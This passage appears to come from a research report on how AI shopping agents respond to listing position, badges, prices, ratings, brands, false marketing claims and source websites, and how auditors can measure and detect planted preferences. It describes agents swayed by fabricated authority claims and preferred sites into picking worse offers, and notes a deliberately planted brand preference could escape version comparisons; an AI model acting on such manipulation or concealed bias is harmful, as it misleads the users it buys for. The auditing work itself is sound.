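All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to an offer's score and the second column adds 0.557, so an offer in both scores 1.781 more than an identical one at the bottom right. Its weight is exp(1.781), or 5.94, if the bottom-right offer's is 1. With eight identical products, the weights total 22.0, so the model would choose the bottom-right offer 4.5% of the time (1 ÷ 22.0) and the one in the top row's second column 27% of the time (5.94 ÷ 22.0).

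The table repeats this arithmetic for every slot. An agent indifferent to position would give each slot 12.5%.

| Slot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
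| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

An auditor who always put Kestrel at the top left would measure a 37% share with GPT-4.1 and might conclude that the model strongly prefers the brand. With Claude Sonnet 4, the same mistake would make Kestrel look slightly unpopular. No single correction for position works for both models. Shops that want to promote a product also face this problem, because the best slot for one agent is mediocre for another.

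These shares were calculated with a formula, not measured in trials with identical products. They may not hold up in such trials, because the same formula gives predictions that are far too low for Claude Sonnet 4 in two of the simple tests. It predicts that an offer 1% cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones would sell in about 13% of trials, barely above chance, but the actual figure was 99.5%. For an offer rated 0.1 stars higher, it predicts about 18%, but the actual figure was 71%.

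The formula fails here because it assumes that a price difference has the same effect in every choice. Claude evidently treats a small discount as decisive when the offers are otherwise identical, and as minor when they differ in several ways. The effect of position may vary just as much. Among identical offers, it could be larger than the table suggests, because the agent has nothing else to choose by, or smaller, if the agent falls back on some other rule. The coefficients are best read as averages over pages like those the researchers generated, which showed eight different products with random changes to each.

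### Badges

The "Sponsored" tag made all three models less likely to choose a product. A product with a 10% share falls to 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% with GPT-4.1 and 7.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The effect is small, and for Claude it is barely statistically significant.

The "Overall Pick" tag had a much larger effect, raising a 10% share to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. Claude's figure comes from multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by exp(1.060), or 2.89, and converting the result back to a percentage. The "Only X Remaining" tag, which often works as a sales tactic on people, had no measurable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to choose an offer.

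A sponsored listing can still benefit a seller because it comes with better placement. Allouah and colleagues point out that their estimate covers only the effect of the tag in a fixed position, but their coefficients can be used to roughly calculate the combined effect. If a seller with a 10% share pays to move from the bottom row to the top row in the same column, and the shop adds the tag, its share rises to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it rises only to 11%, because the tag cancels most of the benefit of the move. All this assumes that the agent has no instructions on how to treat sponsored offers, though an operator can provide them.

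It is harder to say whether the models overreact to "Overall Pick". In the experiment, the researchers assigned the tag at random, so it carried no information about the product, but the agent couldn't know that. On a real site, the tag might reflect sales, returns and reviews that the agent cannot see, and trusting it could be sensible. It could also reflect the site's profit margin. The experiment does show that whoever controls the tag can more than quadruple a product's share of Gemini's choices without changing the product or the model.

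### Price, ratings and reviews

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. For each model, a 10% price cut raises a product's share from 10% to about 12%. Price elasticity is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. For a product with a small share, the models' elasticities range from −1.6 to −2.2, which Allouah and colleagues describe as broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

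An extra 0.1 stars raises a 10% share to 15.4% with Claude, 16.0% with Gemini and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. With all three models, this helps a seller more than a 10% discount. The same coefficients imply that moving from the bottom row to the top offsets roughly a doubling of the price with Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini.

These differences in taste need not reflect bias, since one shopper can reasonably care more about ratings than another. But they make unexplained preferences harder to detect. A brand with unusually high ratings will do better with GPT-4.1 than with Claude Sonnet 4 even if neither model favors the name itself, so an auditor who compares the two models' raw shares could mistake the effect of ratings for a brand preference.

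### What a new title can do

Another ACES experiment tested how much of the product effect can come from a few words in the title. The researchers first measured each product's share over 200 trials per category. They then randomly picked one product per category from those that had sold at least once, and asked GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, to propose a better title without inventing features. They gave it a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products. Finally, they put the new title on the page and repeated the 200 trials with the same sequence of shuffles.

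On average, the product's share rose by 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the new titles made no detectable difference. Six of the 24 combinations of category and buyer showed statistically significant gains, ranging from 9 to nearly 24 points. If the titles had no effect, about one of the 24 would show a significant gain by chance, so most of the six are probably real.

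With GPT-4.1 as buyer, the largest gain went to an Aothia mousepad. Its old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector" and then listed the other features. The new one began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". The mousepad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and 2.0 with Gemini, though the Gemini gain could be chance. The brand, picture, price and rating stayed the same.

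An auditor comparing Aothia with its rivals before and after the rewrite could have reached different conclusions about the brand. A large product effect is therefore weak evidence of a brand preference unless the auditor has swapped the names while keeping the titles and pictures the same. ACES measures the effects of position, badges, price, ratings and reviews well, but it did not swap names and does not separate the remaining influences from one another.

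### Text-only lists and instructions to ignore position

The position effects might come from how a model reads images. For example, it might read the top of a screenshot more reliably than the bottom. To test this, the researchers replaced the page with a text-only list of the eight offers in a data format (JSON). Shops could give agents such lists instead of web pages.

Position still affected choices, but the pattern changed. With Claude Sonnet 4, the advantage declined steadily down the list. By the same arithmetic as before, it would choose the first of eight identical products about 30% of the time and the last 4%. GPT-4.1 would choose the first about 27% of the time, with smaller peaks at the third and fifth places. Gemini 2.5 Flash would choose the third most often, about 22% of the time. The Gemini estimates are less precise because the researchers ran only 100 trials per category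 with that model. Slides by Allouah and colleagues show that, for Gemini, only third place differs significantly from last place.

Badges had an even larger effect in the list than on the page. "Overall Pick" raised a 10% share to 58.4% with Claude, 55.6% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini. "Sponsored" cut a 10% share to 1.8% with GPT-4.1. The effect was probably larger because each badge has its own true-or-false field in the list, whereas on the page the model has to detect a small label in a picture.

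Some of the increase may also be an artefact of the logit model, which measures every effect relative to the randomness in an agent's choices. If those choices become more consistent, all the coefficients grow, even if the relative importance of each feature stays the same. Claude's coefficient for ratings doubled between the page and the list, and its coefficient for price grew by more than half. But for all three models, the coefficient for "Overall Pick" grew faster than the one for price, so the tag itself does seem to have become more important.

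Allouah and colleagues tested the simplest remedy for a position effect by telling the agents to ignore position and judge only by the title, price, ratings, reviews and perhaps tags. On the web page, most of the effect remained. The top row's coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039 with Claude, from 1.076 to 0.977 with GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 with Gemini. For Claude, the top row still multiplied an offer's odds by 2.8, compared with 3.5 before. The researchers write that the change for Claude isn't statistically significant, but it appears to be, given the standard errors they print, about 0.045 for each coefficient.

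Adding another sentence that told the agent the user was price sensitive had a much greater effect. The price coefficient went from about −1.7 to −5.6 with Claude and from −1.6 to −9.2 with GPT-4.1. The influence of "Overall Pick" almost disappeared with both. The top-row effect fell by about half with Claude and somewhat less with GPT-4.1, and with Gemini it turned into a slight preference for the bottom row. In the text-only list, GPT-4.1 no longer showed a detectable preference for the first position.

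This fits the results of the simple tests. Position has the most influence when the agent has no clear criterion, and less when the user supplies one. Telling the agent what to prioritize reduces that influence more than telling it what to ignore. Vague requests are useful to an auditor looking for unexplained preferences because they leave the most room for such preferences to appear, but the results will overstate how much the preferences affect users who say what they want.

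### Changes between versions of a model

The researchers first tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google replaced it with the final release while they were writing up the results, and they repeated some of the trials with the same products. With the final release, the best-selling office lamp changed from TORCHSTAR to SUNMORY, and the best-selling toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. The Fitbit Versa and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25% in market share, apparently measured in percentage points.

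The row preference also shifted, from very slightly favoring the bottom row in the preview to favoring the top row more strongly in the release. The coefficient for the top row rose from −0.071 to 0.586. With identical products, these figures would give the top row 48% of purchases in the preview and 64% in the release.

The released version of Gemini 2.5 Flash also changed while keeping the same name. Its top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 in early August 2025 to 0.659 in late September. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change over the same period. The researchers don't identify the cause of Gemini's change.

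The effect of the model update is probably the most important result in ACES for anyone looking for planted preferences. An ordinary product lost about a quarter of the market between two versions of one model, and nothing suggests that Google meant to harm Fitbit or Kenmore. A deliberate ten-point shift towards a favoured brand would not have stood out in this update, so comparing a new version with the old one, a natural way to look for tampering, could miss it.

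Newer models appear to behave similarly. In a later poster about ACES, the same team (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again describes position effects that differ between models, a penalty for sponsored offers, a large benefit from the platform's endorsement, and a preference for cheaper, better-rated and more widely reviewed products. The directions of these effects have thus persisted through at least one generation of models, but given the Gemini 2.5 Flash results, their sizes may have changed.

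### Why other experiments give different answers

Other researchers have also found that agents respond to presentation, but they disagree on which positions agents favour and how strongly. Some of the disagreement arises because "position" means different things in different experiments. In ACES, it is a place on a page or in a list, and the agent sees all eight offers at once. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents, offers arrive one after another, and customers' agents favour the first proposal they receive. A business would therefore gain by replying quickly in such a market, but not in ACES.

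The quality of the options can also change which positions a model favours. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports tests in which language models compared résumés and colours. The models favoured the first option when all the options were good, and later ones when the options were worse. In comparisons of three, they also tended to favour the middle option, somewhat as Claude Sonnet 4 favours the middle columns in ACES. These tasks differ from shopping, so the pattern may not carry over to shops. If it does, a coefficient that averages over all pages would hide it. A model could prefer the first offer among eight excellent staplers and the last among eight poor ones, and appear almost neutral overall.

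Reasoning is another possible cause of disagreement. Allouah and colleagues switched it off. Wadi and Ma ran about 7,000 sessions with five models in an August 2026 study that also drew on field data from human shoppers. They found weaker position effects when the models reasoned more, which would make sense if agents use position as a shortcut when they haven't compared the offers thoroughly. The ACES figures may therefore be too high for agents that reason at length before they buy. They may still be about right for cheap, fast agents, which a shop or app that handles millions of small purchases has good reason to use.

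Studies also differ in what they vary and what they call "bias". *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* introduces ABxLab, a system for changing prices, ratings and psychological nudges in a realistic web shop. These changes shifted agents' decisions substantially and predictably, and the paper calls agents "strongly biased choosers". That description is fair for nudges, but an agent that buys more of a product when its price falls or its rating rises is doing what its user would want, unless it reacts far too strongly. In both ACES and ABxLab, what appeared on the page easily influenced agents.

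These results don't show that agents are worse than people, because Allouah and colleagues didn't run their experiment on human shoppers. They cite earlier research in which people also bought more from the top of a page and responded to platform badges. They also note that the three models differ so much from one another that most must differ from people in the size of these effects, even where the direction is the same.

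### The limits of a one-page shop

ACES covers only the last step of a purchase. According to slides by Allouah and colleagues, the agent doesn't read reviews, scroll, look at further pages of results, or go back and forth between products. It also has no information about the user's past purchases. The researchers chose this design so that a failure to operate the website wouldn't be mistaken for a preference for a product. The design serves that purpose well, but each omission could make the results differ from those in a real shop.

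Search probably matters most. A real agent first decides what to search for, and the shop decides which offers to return. In ACES, the lowest position is the bottom row of a page that the agent always sees in full. On a real site, an offer might be on the fourth page of results, where the agent never looks, so the position effects in ACES could easily understate the advantage of a high rank.

Other omissions could work in the opposite direction. An agent that opened each product's page would see the full specification and might then rely less on position and badges. It would also see more of the seller's claims, which could affect its choice too. A simulation with only one page cannot show which of these effects would be strongest.

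The choice of products is also narrow. Each category has the same eight listings throughout, all from a single American retailer. The products are real, so they may have appeared in the models' training data.

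## What a brand name or a seller's claim is worth in price and star rating

An agent that always picks Kestrel when two staplers are otherwise identical might switch to Harrow as soon as Harrow costs a cent less, or it might keep buying Kestrel at twice the price. Either way, Kestrel's choice share between the otherwise identical staplers is 100%. To measure the strength of the preference, an auditor has to make the favoured offer worse, or its rival better, until the agent switches.

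### Known brands against invented ones

Chu and Hou asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to choose between one real skincare brand and nine fictional ones, and the models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The real brand was CeraVe for moisturiser and cleanser, Paula's Choice for exfoliant and EltaMD for sunscreen. The prompts, in English and Chinese, asked for one product for a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin. Their Incumbent Advantage Index was therefore 10, its maximum, for every model in both languages.

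Chu and Hou then paired the real brand with a single fictional one and varied the quality of each. The real brand won about 97% of the time when the two products were equally good or equally bad, but only 3% of the time when it was clearly the worse product. They call the 3% figure the Brand Override Rate.

To find out how much better the fictional brand's product has to be to win, the researchers improved one of its features at a time, in four steps, over 9,220 valid trials. The Breakthrough Rate is the share of trials that the fictional brand wins.

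| Feature improved | No advantage | Smallest advantage | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (smallest step 0.1 stars) | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75.1% |
| Price (smallest step 10% off) | 3.6% | 66.8% | 81.5% |
| Number of reviews (smallest step twice as many) | 4.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% |

Chu and Hou drew a straight line between the first two columns to estimate that the fictional brand reaches 50% with an extra 0.075 stars, a 7.3% discount or 1.6 times as many reviews. They didn't test anything between zero and 0.1 stars, so if the true curve jumps suddenly, the real threshold could be anywhere in that range.

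More seriously, the average hides large differences between the models. With 0.1 extra stars, the fictional brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Its win rate with Claude levelled off at 42.5%, so the real brand kept its majority at every rating advantage tested, and the 0.075-star threshold doesn't apply to Claude.

Shoppers can't easily judge skincare before buying it, which might make a familiar name unusually valuable. So Chu and Hou repeated these tests with USB-C cables and AA batteries, using Anker and Duracell as the real brands. The real brand again won every valid trial among ten otherwise identical products. The estimated rating threshold was 0.07 stars for batteries and 0.13 for cables. Chu and Hou suggest that Anker is harder to beat because the models learned more about it in training, but they did not measure this.

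It's also possible that the models penalize unknown names and don't favor CeraVe in particular. Chu and Hou reply that a penalty on unknown names would produce a high threshold, and that the threshold would be the same for Anker and Duracell. This is a good argument against a severe, uniform penalty, but a mild one would still fit the results. A contest between two well-known brands, which they didn't run, would be a better test.

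### Converting a marketing claim into stars

Chu and Hou next kept the specifications equal and added marketing copy to the fictional product only. The authority version falsely described it as co-developed with dermatologists and validated in a peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants. The fictional brand won 73.3% of trials with this copy and 50.7% with popularity claims. It won only 10% to 13% with claims of scarcity, warnings of skin damage or comparisons with more expensive products, against about 4% with no marketing copy.

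The Bias Surplus Value of the authority text is the real improvement that would have had the same effect. An extra 0.1 stars gave the fictional brand 64.3%, and an extra 0.2 gave it 76.7%. The authority text gave it 73.3%, which by linear interpolation is equivalent to an extra 0.17 stars. By the same method, the text is equivalent to a 15.3% discount or 1.9 times as many reviews.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The 95% interval around 73.3% runs from 58.9% to 86.7%. The lower end is equivalent to a rating advantage of about 0.09 stars, but the upper end has no equivalent because no rating advantage raised the average win rate above 77%. Claude's result can't be converted to stars either, because it chose the product with the authority claim 55% of the time but chose the higher-rated product at most 42.5% of the time, whatever the rating advantage. Chu and Hou did not test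 the claims on cables or batteries, where a buyer can check more of the specification.

Stronger wording doesn't always help. A more boastful version, claiming a Stanford partnership and an award, raised the fictional brand's share to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini but cut it to 8.8% with Claude.

The value of a claim also depends on how many rivals make it. In a list of ten products, adding the authority text to one fictional brand reduced the real brand's share from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine fictional brands had the text, the real brand's share recovered to 93.8%. The claim no longer set any one product apart, so the models mostly chose the familiar brand again.

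### Raising the price until the agent switches

Chu and Hou measured the effects of price and of claims in separate experiments and then matched the results. Buecheler and colleagues made the two compete in the same choice. They tested sellers' claims, not brand names, but the procedure would work for either:

1. Write a matched pair, such as two headphones with the same price, rating, number of ratings and specifications, and descriptions of similar length.
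2. Add the sentence under test to one description.
3. Counterbalance the order of the products and which of them carries the sentence. This makes four arrangements, with six trials of each.
4. Repeat those 24 trials with the price of the product that carries the sentence raised by 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26%. The rival's price stays the same.
5. Do this for six pairs, which makes 1,152 trials per claim. Average the results at each price and find where the share falls to 50%.

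In each trial, the agent sees two products and chooses one by replying "Left" or "Right". The main audit has 113,472 trials across seven models and two product categories (headphones and coffee machines).

The 50% point usually falls between two of the tested prices, so the researchers interpolate. Suppose Kestrel's stapler carries a best-seller claim, and the agent chooses it 62% of the time when it costs 8% more than Harrow's and 42% of the time when it costs 12% more. The share must fall 12 of the 20 points between those prices to reach 50%, so the crossing is 60% of the way across, at 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 10.4%. If Harrow's stapler costs $12, the claim is worth about $1.25.

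### Equal shares, unequal prices

The table shows results for headphones with GPT-4o, an older model, and the only one on which the researchers ran every claim.

| Sentence added | Share at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing." | 99% | 2.0% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 100% | 12.9% |
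| "Recommended by audio experts." | 100% | 19.8% |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | 100% | 21.4% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (rival: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 72% | 22.3% |

Six of the test conditions, including the first five here, won at least 95% of ties, but their price-equivalents range from 1.6% to 21.4%. The serial number, for example, gives the shopper no reason to prefer the product, yet it won 99% of ties. An auditor who looked only at ties would have rated it as highly as an expert recommendation, but GPT-4o stopped choosing the product with the serial number when its price rose by about 2%.

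The last row shows that the two measures can even disagree about which claim is stronger. The "9 out of 10" wording won fewer ties than the scarcity claim but withstood a price increase about fourteen times as large. A simple model that Buecheler and colleagues use shows how this can happen:

log(odds of choosing the product) = pull of the claim − price sensitivity × extra price

The share reaches 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the price-equivalent is the pull divided by the price sensitivity. For example, two agents might both choose Kestrel 99% of the time at equal prices, a log-odds of 4.6. If each extra 1% on Kestrel's price lowers the log-odds by 2 for one agent and by 0.2 for the other, their price-equivalents are 2.3% and 23%.

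Price sensitivity varies even within one model. For GPT-4o, each extra 1% in price lowered the log-odds of choosing a product by about 1.1 when neither product had a claim, by 0.3 with the best-seller claim, and by 0.1 with the "9 out of 10" wording. An agent can therefore keep choosing a product with a claim at a high price either because the claim attracts it or because price matters less when the claim is present, and the price-equivalent doesn't separate these two effects.

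The content of a claim mattered as well as its form. On a coffee machine, a recommendation by "audio experts" was worth only 1.9%, while one by "coffee experts" was worth 21.6%. (The same method could put a price on a shop's badge, such as "Overall Pick" in ACES.)

Among the other models, the expert recommendation was worth a price difference of 14.0% with Llama-3.3-70B, 4.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for each option instead of text, chose the recommended product in every tie but stopped choosing it at a price difference of 1.5%.

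These percentages are imprecise. The pooled figure for the 10,000-customer claim is 12.9%, but the results for the six pairs of headphones range from 10.0% to more than 26%. Buecheler and colleagues advise trusting the order of the claims and the rough size of the percentages, not the exact values.

### When the crossing is missing or misleading

Sometimes the share never falls to 50%. With coffee machines, GPT-4o still chose the "9 out of 10" product more than half the time at the highest price tested. The researchers report this as "26+", a censored value, because the true figure lies beyond the tested range. Averaging it in as 26 will understate the effect. Values can also be censored at the low end. Claude Sonnet chose the product with "only a few left" in 19% of trials at equal prices, so that claim's price-equivalent is zero or less, and an auditor would have to cut the product's price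 to find where the share reaches 50%.

A model that keeps choosing a product with a seller's claim as its price rises may simply be insensitive to price. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, still chose the product with the best-seller claim about 70% of the time when it cost more than twice as much as the alternative. To test whether the claim or insensitivity to price explained this, the researchers offered the model two identical products without any claim. It chose the one that cost 10% more in 44% of trials, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. Nova Micro barely responds to price, so price can't be used to measure its preferences.

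A model that nearly always picks the first option can also produce a false crossing. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials, so with the order counterbalanced, its share stayed close to 50% at every price, as if it were indifferent. Small random variations around 50% can then look like a real crossing. The usual calculation gives Llama a price-equivalent of 12% for "Chosen by over 1,000 customers", which the researchers rightly disregard.

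*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models on a choice of hotels in New York. Five of them, all small models with openly available weights, chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time.

Models that compare the products also have a milder version of the habit. When two identical products without claims cost the same, all seven models that Buecheler and colleagues tested nearly always took the first. GPT-4o switched to the second when the first cost 1.0% more, and Llama-3.3-70B switched at 3.2%. GPT-4o mini switched only at 14.0%, and Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B still took the first product even when it cost 80% more.

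### Breaking ties or overriding merit

A preference breaks ties if it decides the choice only when the offers are otherwise equal or nearly so. It overrides merit if it makes the agent accept a clearly worse offer. GPT-4o's response to the serial number only breaks ties. Its response to the expert recommendation overrides merit, at least if the recommendation is uninformative, since the user would pay almost a fifth more for the same headphones. Preferences between sellers can also override merit, if an agent buys from a favoured site when another has the better offer.

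There is no natural boundary between preferences that break ties and those that override merit, and one threshold may not be enough to classify a preference. In Chu and Hou's rating test, the fictional brand's average win rate jumped to 64% at the first step in its rating advantage and then levelled off at about 75%, so the real brand still won about a quarter of the trials however large that advantage became. Most of those wins must have come from Claude, which usually chose the real brand despite its lower rating. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini mostly used the name to break ties. An auditor should therefore report how often the preferred brand still wins against a much better rival, as well as the advantage at which the rival wins half the time.

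Chu and Hou's results also suggest that brand acts as a tie-breaker. In 14,395 trials in which models ranked ten products, price, rating and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, and brand explained only 1.2%. But these percentages depend on how much the products varied in quality, which was set to high, medium or low. A high-quality product ranked first and a low-quality one close to last, whatever the brand. At medium quality, the real brand's average rank was 1.5 and a fictional brand's was 5.6. If all the products had been of medium quality, brand would have explained far more of the variation.

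The distinction matters for detecting planted preferences. If CeraVe already wins every tie, a developer who secretly promoted it could not raise that share, but the price-equivalent might rise from 7% to 20%, which an auditor could measure. A very weak planted preference could take an unknown brand from winning no ties to winning all of them. In a market full of near-identical cables, that could be worth a great deal to the seller while costing each buyer almost nothing.

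### Do star ratings make every preference look small?

A lead of 0.075 stars is trivial only if a tenth of a star has little effect on a model's choice. Models may give ratings so much weight that any preference looks small when measured in stars.

There is good evidence that AI shopping agents weight ratings heavily. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* compared how 17 models and 30 people chose between the same pairs of products, whose ratings differed by at most half a star. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points. For the people, the increase was five points and not statistically significant. The size of the gap made little further difference to the models, which seemed to respond mainly to which rating was higher.

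In his hotel test, Kireyev estimated how much extra a model would pay for one more point on a ten-point review scale, starting from a room at 250 dollars. He used 179 real hotels and gave each model 3,600 choices. For the 20 models with reliable estimates, the amount ranged from 68 to 1,071 dollars, with a median of 269. Estimates for human guests, which he converted from earlier studies that used different methods, mostly fall between zero and about 60 dollars.

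One point out of ten is half a star out of five, so Kireyev's figures can be converted into the price of a tenth of a star. It comes to about 5% of the room rate for Gemma 2 9B, 9% for GPT-5.4, 22% for the median model and 86% for Phi-4 Mini. In ACES, the coefficients imply that 0.1 stars offsets a price increase of about a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and two-thirds with GPT-4.1. "Less than a tenth of a star" can evidently mean anything from a few per cent of the price to most of it. (Kireyev's dollar values also move with the format of the prompt. Phi-4 Mini's value for a full point fell from 1,020 dollars to 147 when it reasoned before answering.)

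The suspicion about the star scale is therefore justified, but it doesn't overturn Chu and Hou's result, because they also measured the brand's lead in price. That lead equals a 7.3% discount, which is not negligible but is modest for a brand that the agents always choose when products are otherwise equal.

Price has a similar weakness as a measure, because it influences choices more when products differ little in other ways. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, being cheaper raised the chance that Llama 4 Maverick would choose a product by 30 percentage points when ratings varied and by 93 points when they were equal. Products in matched pairs also differ little in other ways, so a small discount may seem enough to offset a brand or a claim. But the brand or claim may gain influence for the same reason, so it isn't obvious whether matched pairs understate or overstate its value.

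Brand preferences persisted among real hotels, which differ in many ways at once. After adjusting for price, stars, reviews, room type and other booking terms, Kireyev found that 11 of the 23 models that didn't simply choose by list position preferred all five major chains to independent hotels. Adjusting for neighbourhood reduced that to seven. GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham was the largest, with a coefficient of 2.17, or 1.23 after the neighbourhood adjustment. Using the model's price coefficient of about 7, these convert to rough price-equivalents of 36% and 19%. The brand and price coefficients come from slightly different statistical models, and the hotels may differ in ways that the adjustments miss, so this is weaker evidence than a matched pair. But both figures are well above the 7.3% that Chu and Hou measured, which suggests that their result should not be taken as typical of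 brands in general.

Kireyev found that two models from the same developer were, on average, no more alike in the chains they favoured than two models from different developers.

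## Which sellers and websites agents prefer or avoid

An agent with no preference between Kestrel and Harrow staplers may still prefer to buy them from a particular website. A simulated shop with only one seller can't reveal this preference. Live search can, because it lists offers from many sites together, but those offers also differ in wording, position and how well they fit the request. Song and colleagues reduce the effect of these differences by comparing only offers that meet the same requirements and appear in the same position.

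### Matched offers from live search

The researchers gave 12 models 4,822 requests: 1,500 for products, 786 for hotels and 2,536 for academic papers. Most are smaller, cheaper models that a business might run at scale, such as GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash. For each request, the model writes a query for a commercial search service and receives up to ten results, each with a title, a text snippet and a web address. It can search again but can't open any pages. The researchers instruct it to select every result that satisfies the request, so it may select several or none.

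The model that checks offers against the user's requirements, such as "machine washable" or a price under 50 dollars, isn't given the site each offer comes from. On a sample of 850 results, its judgments matched human annotators' judgments 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

Two matched offers don't have to meet all of the requirements, and both may lack a price. For shopping alone, comparing matched offers slot by slot across the rotated lists gave about 51,000 to 106,000 comparisons per model.

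### From comparisons to a score

The Bradley–Terry model gives each site a strength score. It uses two sites' scores to calculate the probability that each site wins a comparison and the probability of a tie, in which the agent selects both offers or neither.

Suppose a stapler shop has a strength of 1.5 and the average site has a strength of 1. These numbers are the weights for the two outcomes in which the agent selects only one offer. The weight for a tie is the square root of the two strengths multiplied together, times a tie factor that is the same for all sites. With a tie factor of 2, the tie's weight is 2.45, and the three weights add up to 4.95. The agent therefore selects only the shop's offer in 30% of comparisons (1.5 ÷ 4.95) and only the average site's offer in 20% (1 ÷ 4.95). The rest are ties. The shop's score is the difference, +10 points. For a site of strength *s* and a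 tie factor *t*, the formula is:

score = (s − 1) ÷ (s + 1 + t√s)

Software finds the strengths and the tie factor that best fit all of a model's comparisons at once.

A score of +10 means a gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates, which could be 60% against 50% or 15% against 5%. It doesn't mean that the agent selects the site's offers 10% of the time, or that the site wins 60 contests in 100. Song and colleagues rated between 77 and 175 shopping sites per model, and many are obscure, which lowers the average, so Amazon and Walmart can both score well above it. For any two shopping sites, the predicted difference misses the observed one by roughly 5 to 10 points on average, though some of that is sampling error.

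To decide which apparent preferences for or against a site are real, the researchers resampled the requests at random 10,000 times and refitted the model each time. They call a site preferred or avoided only if the result is still statistically significant after correcting for testing many sites at once.

### Which sites gain and which lose

| Model | Amazon | Walmart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +26 | +20 |
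| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +16 | +21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +15 | +17 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −6 | +11 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | +16 | +24 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | +27 | +25 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +19 | +21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6 | +12 |
| Tulu-3-8B | +5 | +11 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | +6 | +11 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +15 | +17 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | +14 | +15 |

All 12 models prefer Walmart, and all but GPT-5.4-nano prefer Amazon. Only two clearly prefer Target, but none avoids it. Among hotel sites, ten models prefer Booking.com, whose scores across all 12 range from +6 to +21. Six models avoid Expedia, whose scores range from −3 to −21.

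The models largely agree on which sites to prefer or avoid. Song and colleagues looked at the four most common sites in each of the three domains. For ten of these 12 sites, no model prefers the site while another avoids it. The exceptions are Amazon and eBay, which only GPT-5.4-nano avoids. Since the panel includes American and Chinese models from several developers, a preference for Walmart is hardly a sign that any one developer tampered with its model.

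The strength of the preference varies widely, from +11 to +25 for Walmart and from −6 to +27 for Amazon. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models have stronger preferences on average, so these preferences may not go away as models improve.

Many of the sites that models avoid are not really sellers, though some are. Most models show a clear preference for or against eight of the 20 most common domains in the shopping results. They prefer Amazon and Walmart, and they avoid YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. It is sensible for an agent to skip a video when its user wants to buy a rug, even if the video's title mentions every feature the user asked for. In the hotel searches, Facebook and Reddit have some of the lowest scores, down to −52 and −51. But Agoda and Travelocity, which do sell hotel rooms, also score below zero with all 12 models.

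### When a worse offer wins

A preference between equally suitable offers may do the user little harm. To test whether source preference also overrides suitability, Song and colleagues paired offers that met the same requirements, except that the better offer met one more. Among cases in which the agent selected exactly one of the two, it chose the worse offer a median of 68% of the time when that offer came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site. It chose the worse offer 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% when both sites were neutral.

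The gap between 68% and 2% is too large for the site to matter only as a tiebreaker. But it is a poor guide to how shops compare with each other, because so many of the avoided pages belong to social networks. The full results help because they include neutral sites on either side. The table gives the median across the 12 models for shopping requests only.

| Site with the worse offer | Site with the better offer | Worse offer wins |
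|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 83% |
| Neutral | Avoided | 71% |
| Preferred | Neutral | 35% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 20% |
| Neutral | Preferred | 11% |
| Avoided | Neutral | 3% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 1% |

Being on a preferred site raises a worse offer's chance of beating a better one on a neutral site from 20% to 35%. For example, if Walmart's stapler lacks the colour the user asked for and a neutral shop's has it, an agent that selects just one of them will choose Walmart's about a third of the time. The advantage of preferred sites contributes much less to the headline figure of 83% than the penalty on avoided sites does, because a worse offer from a neutral site already beats a better one from an avoided site 71% of the time.

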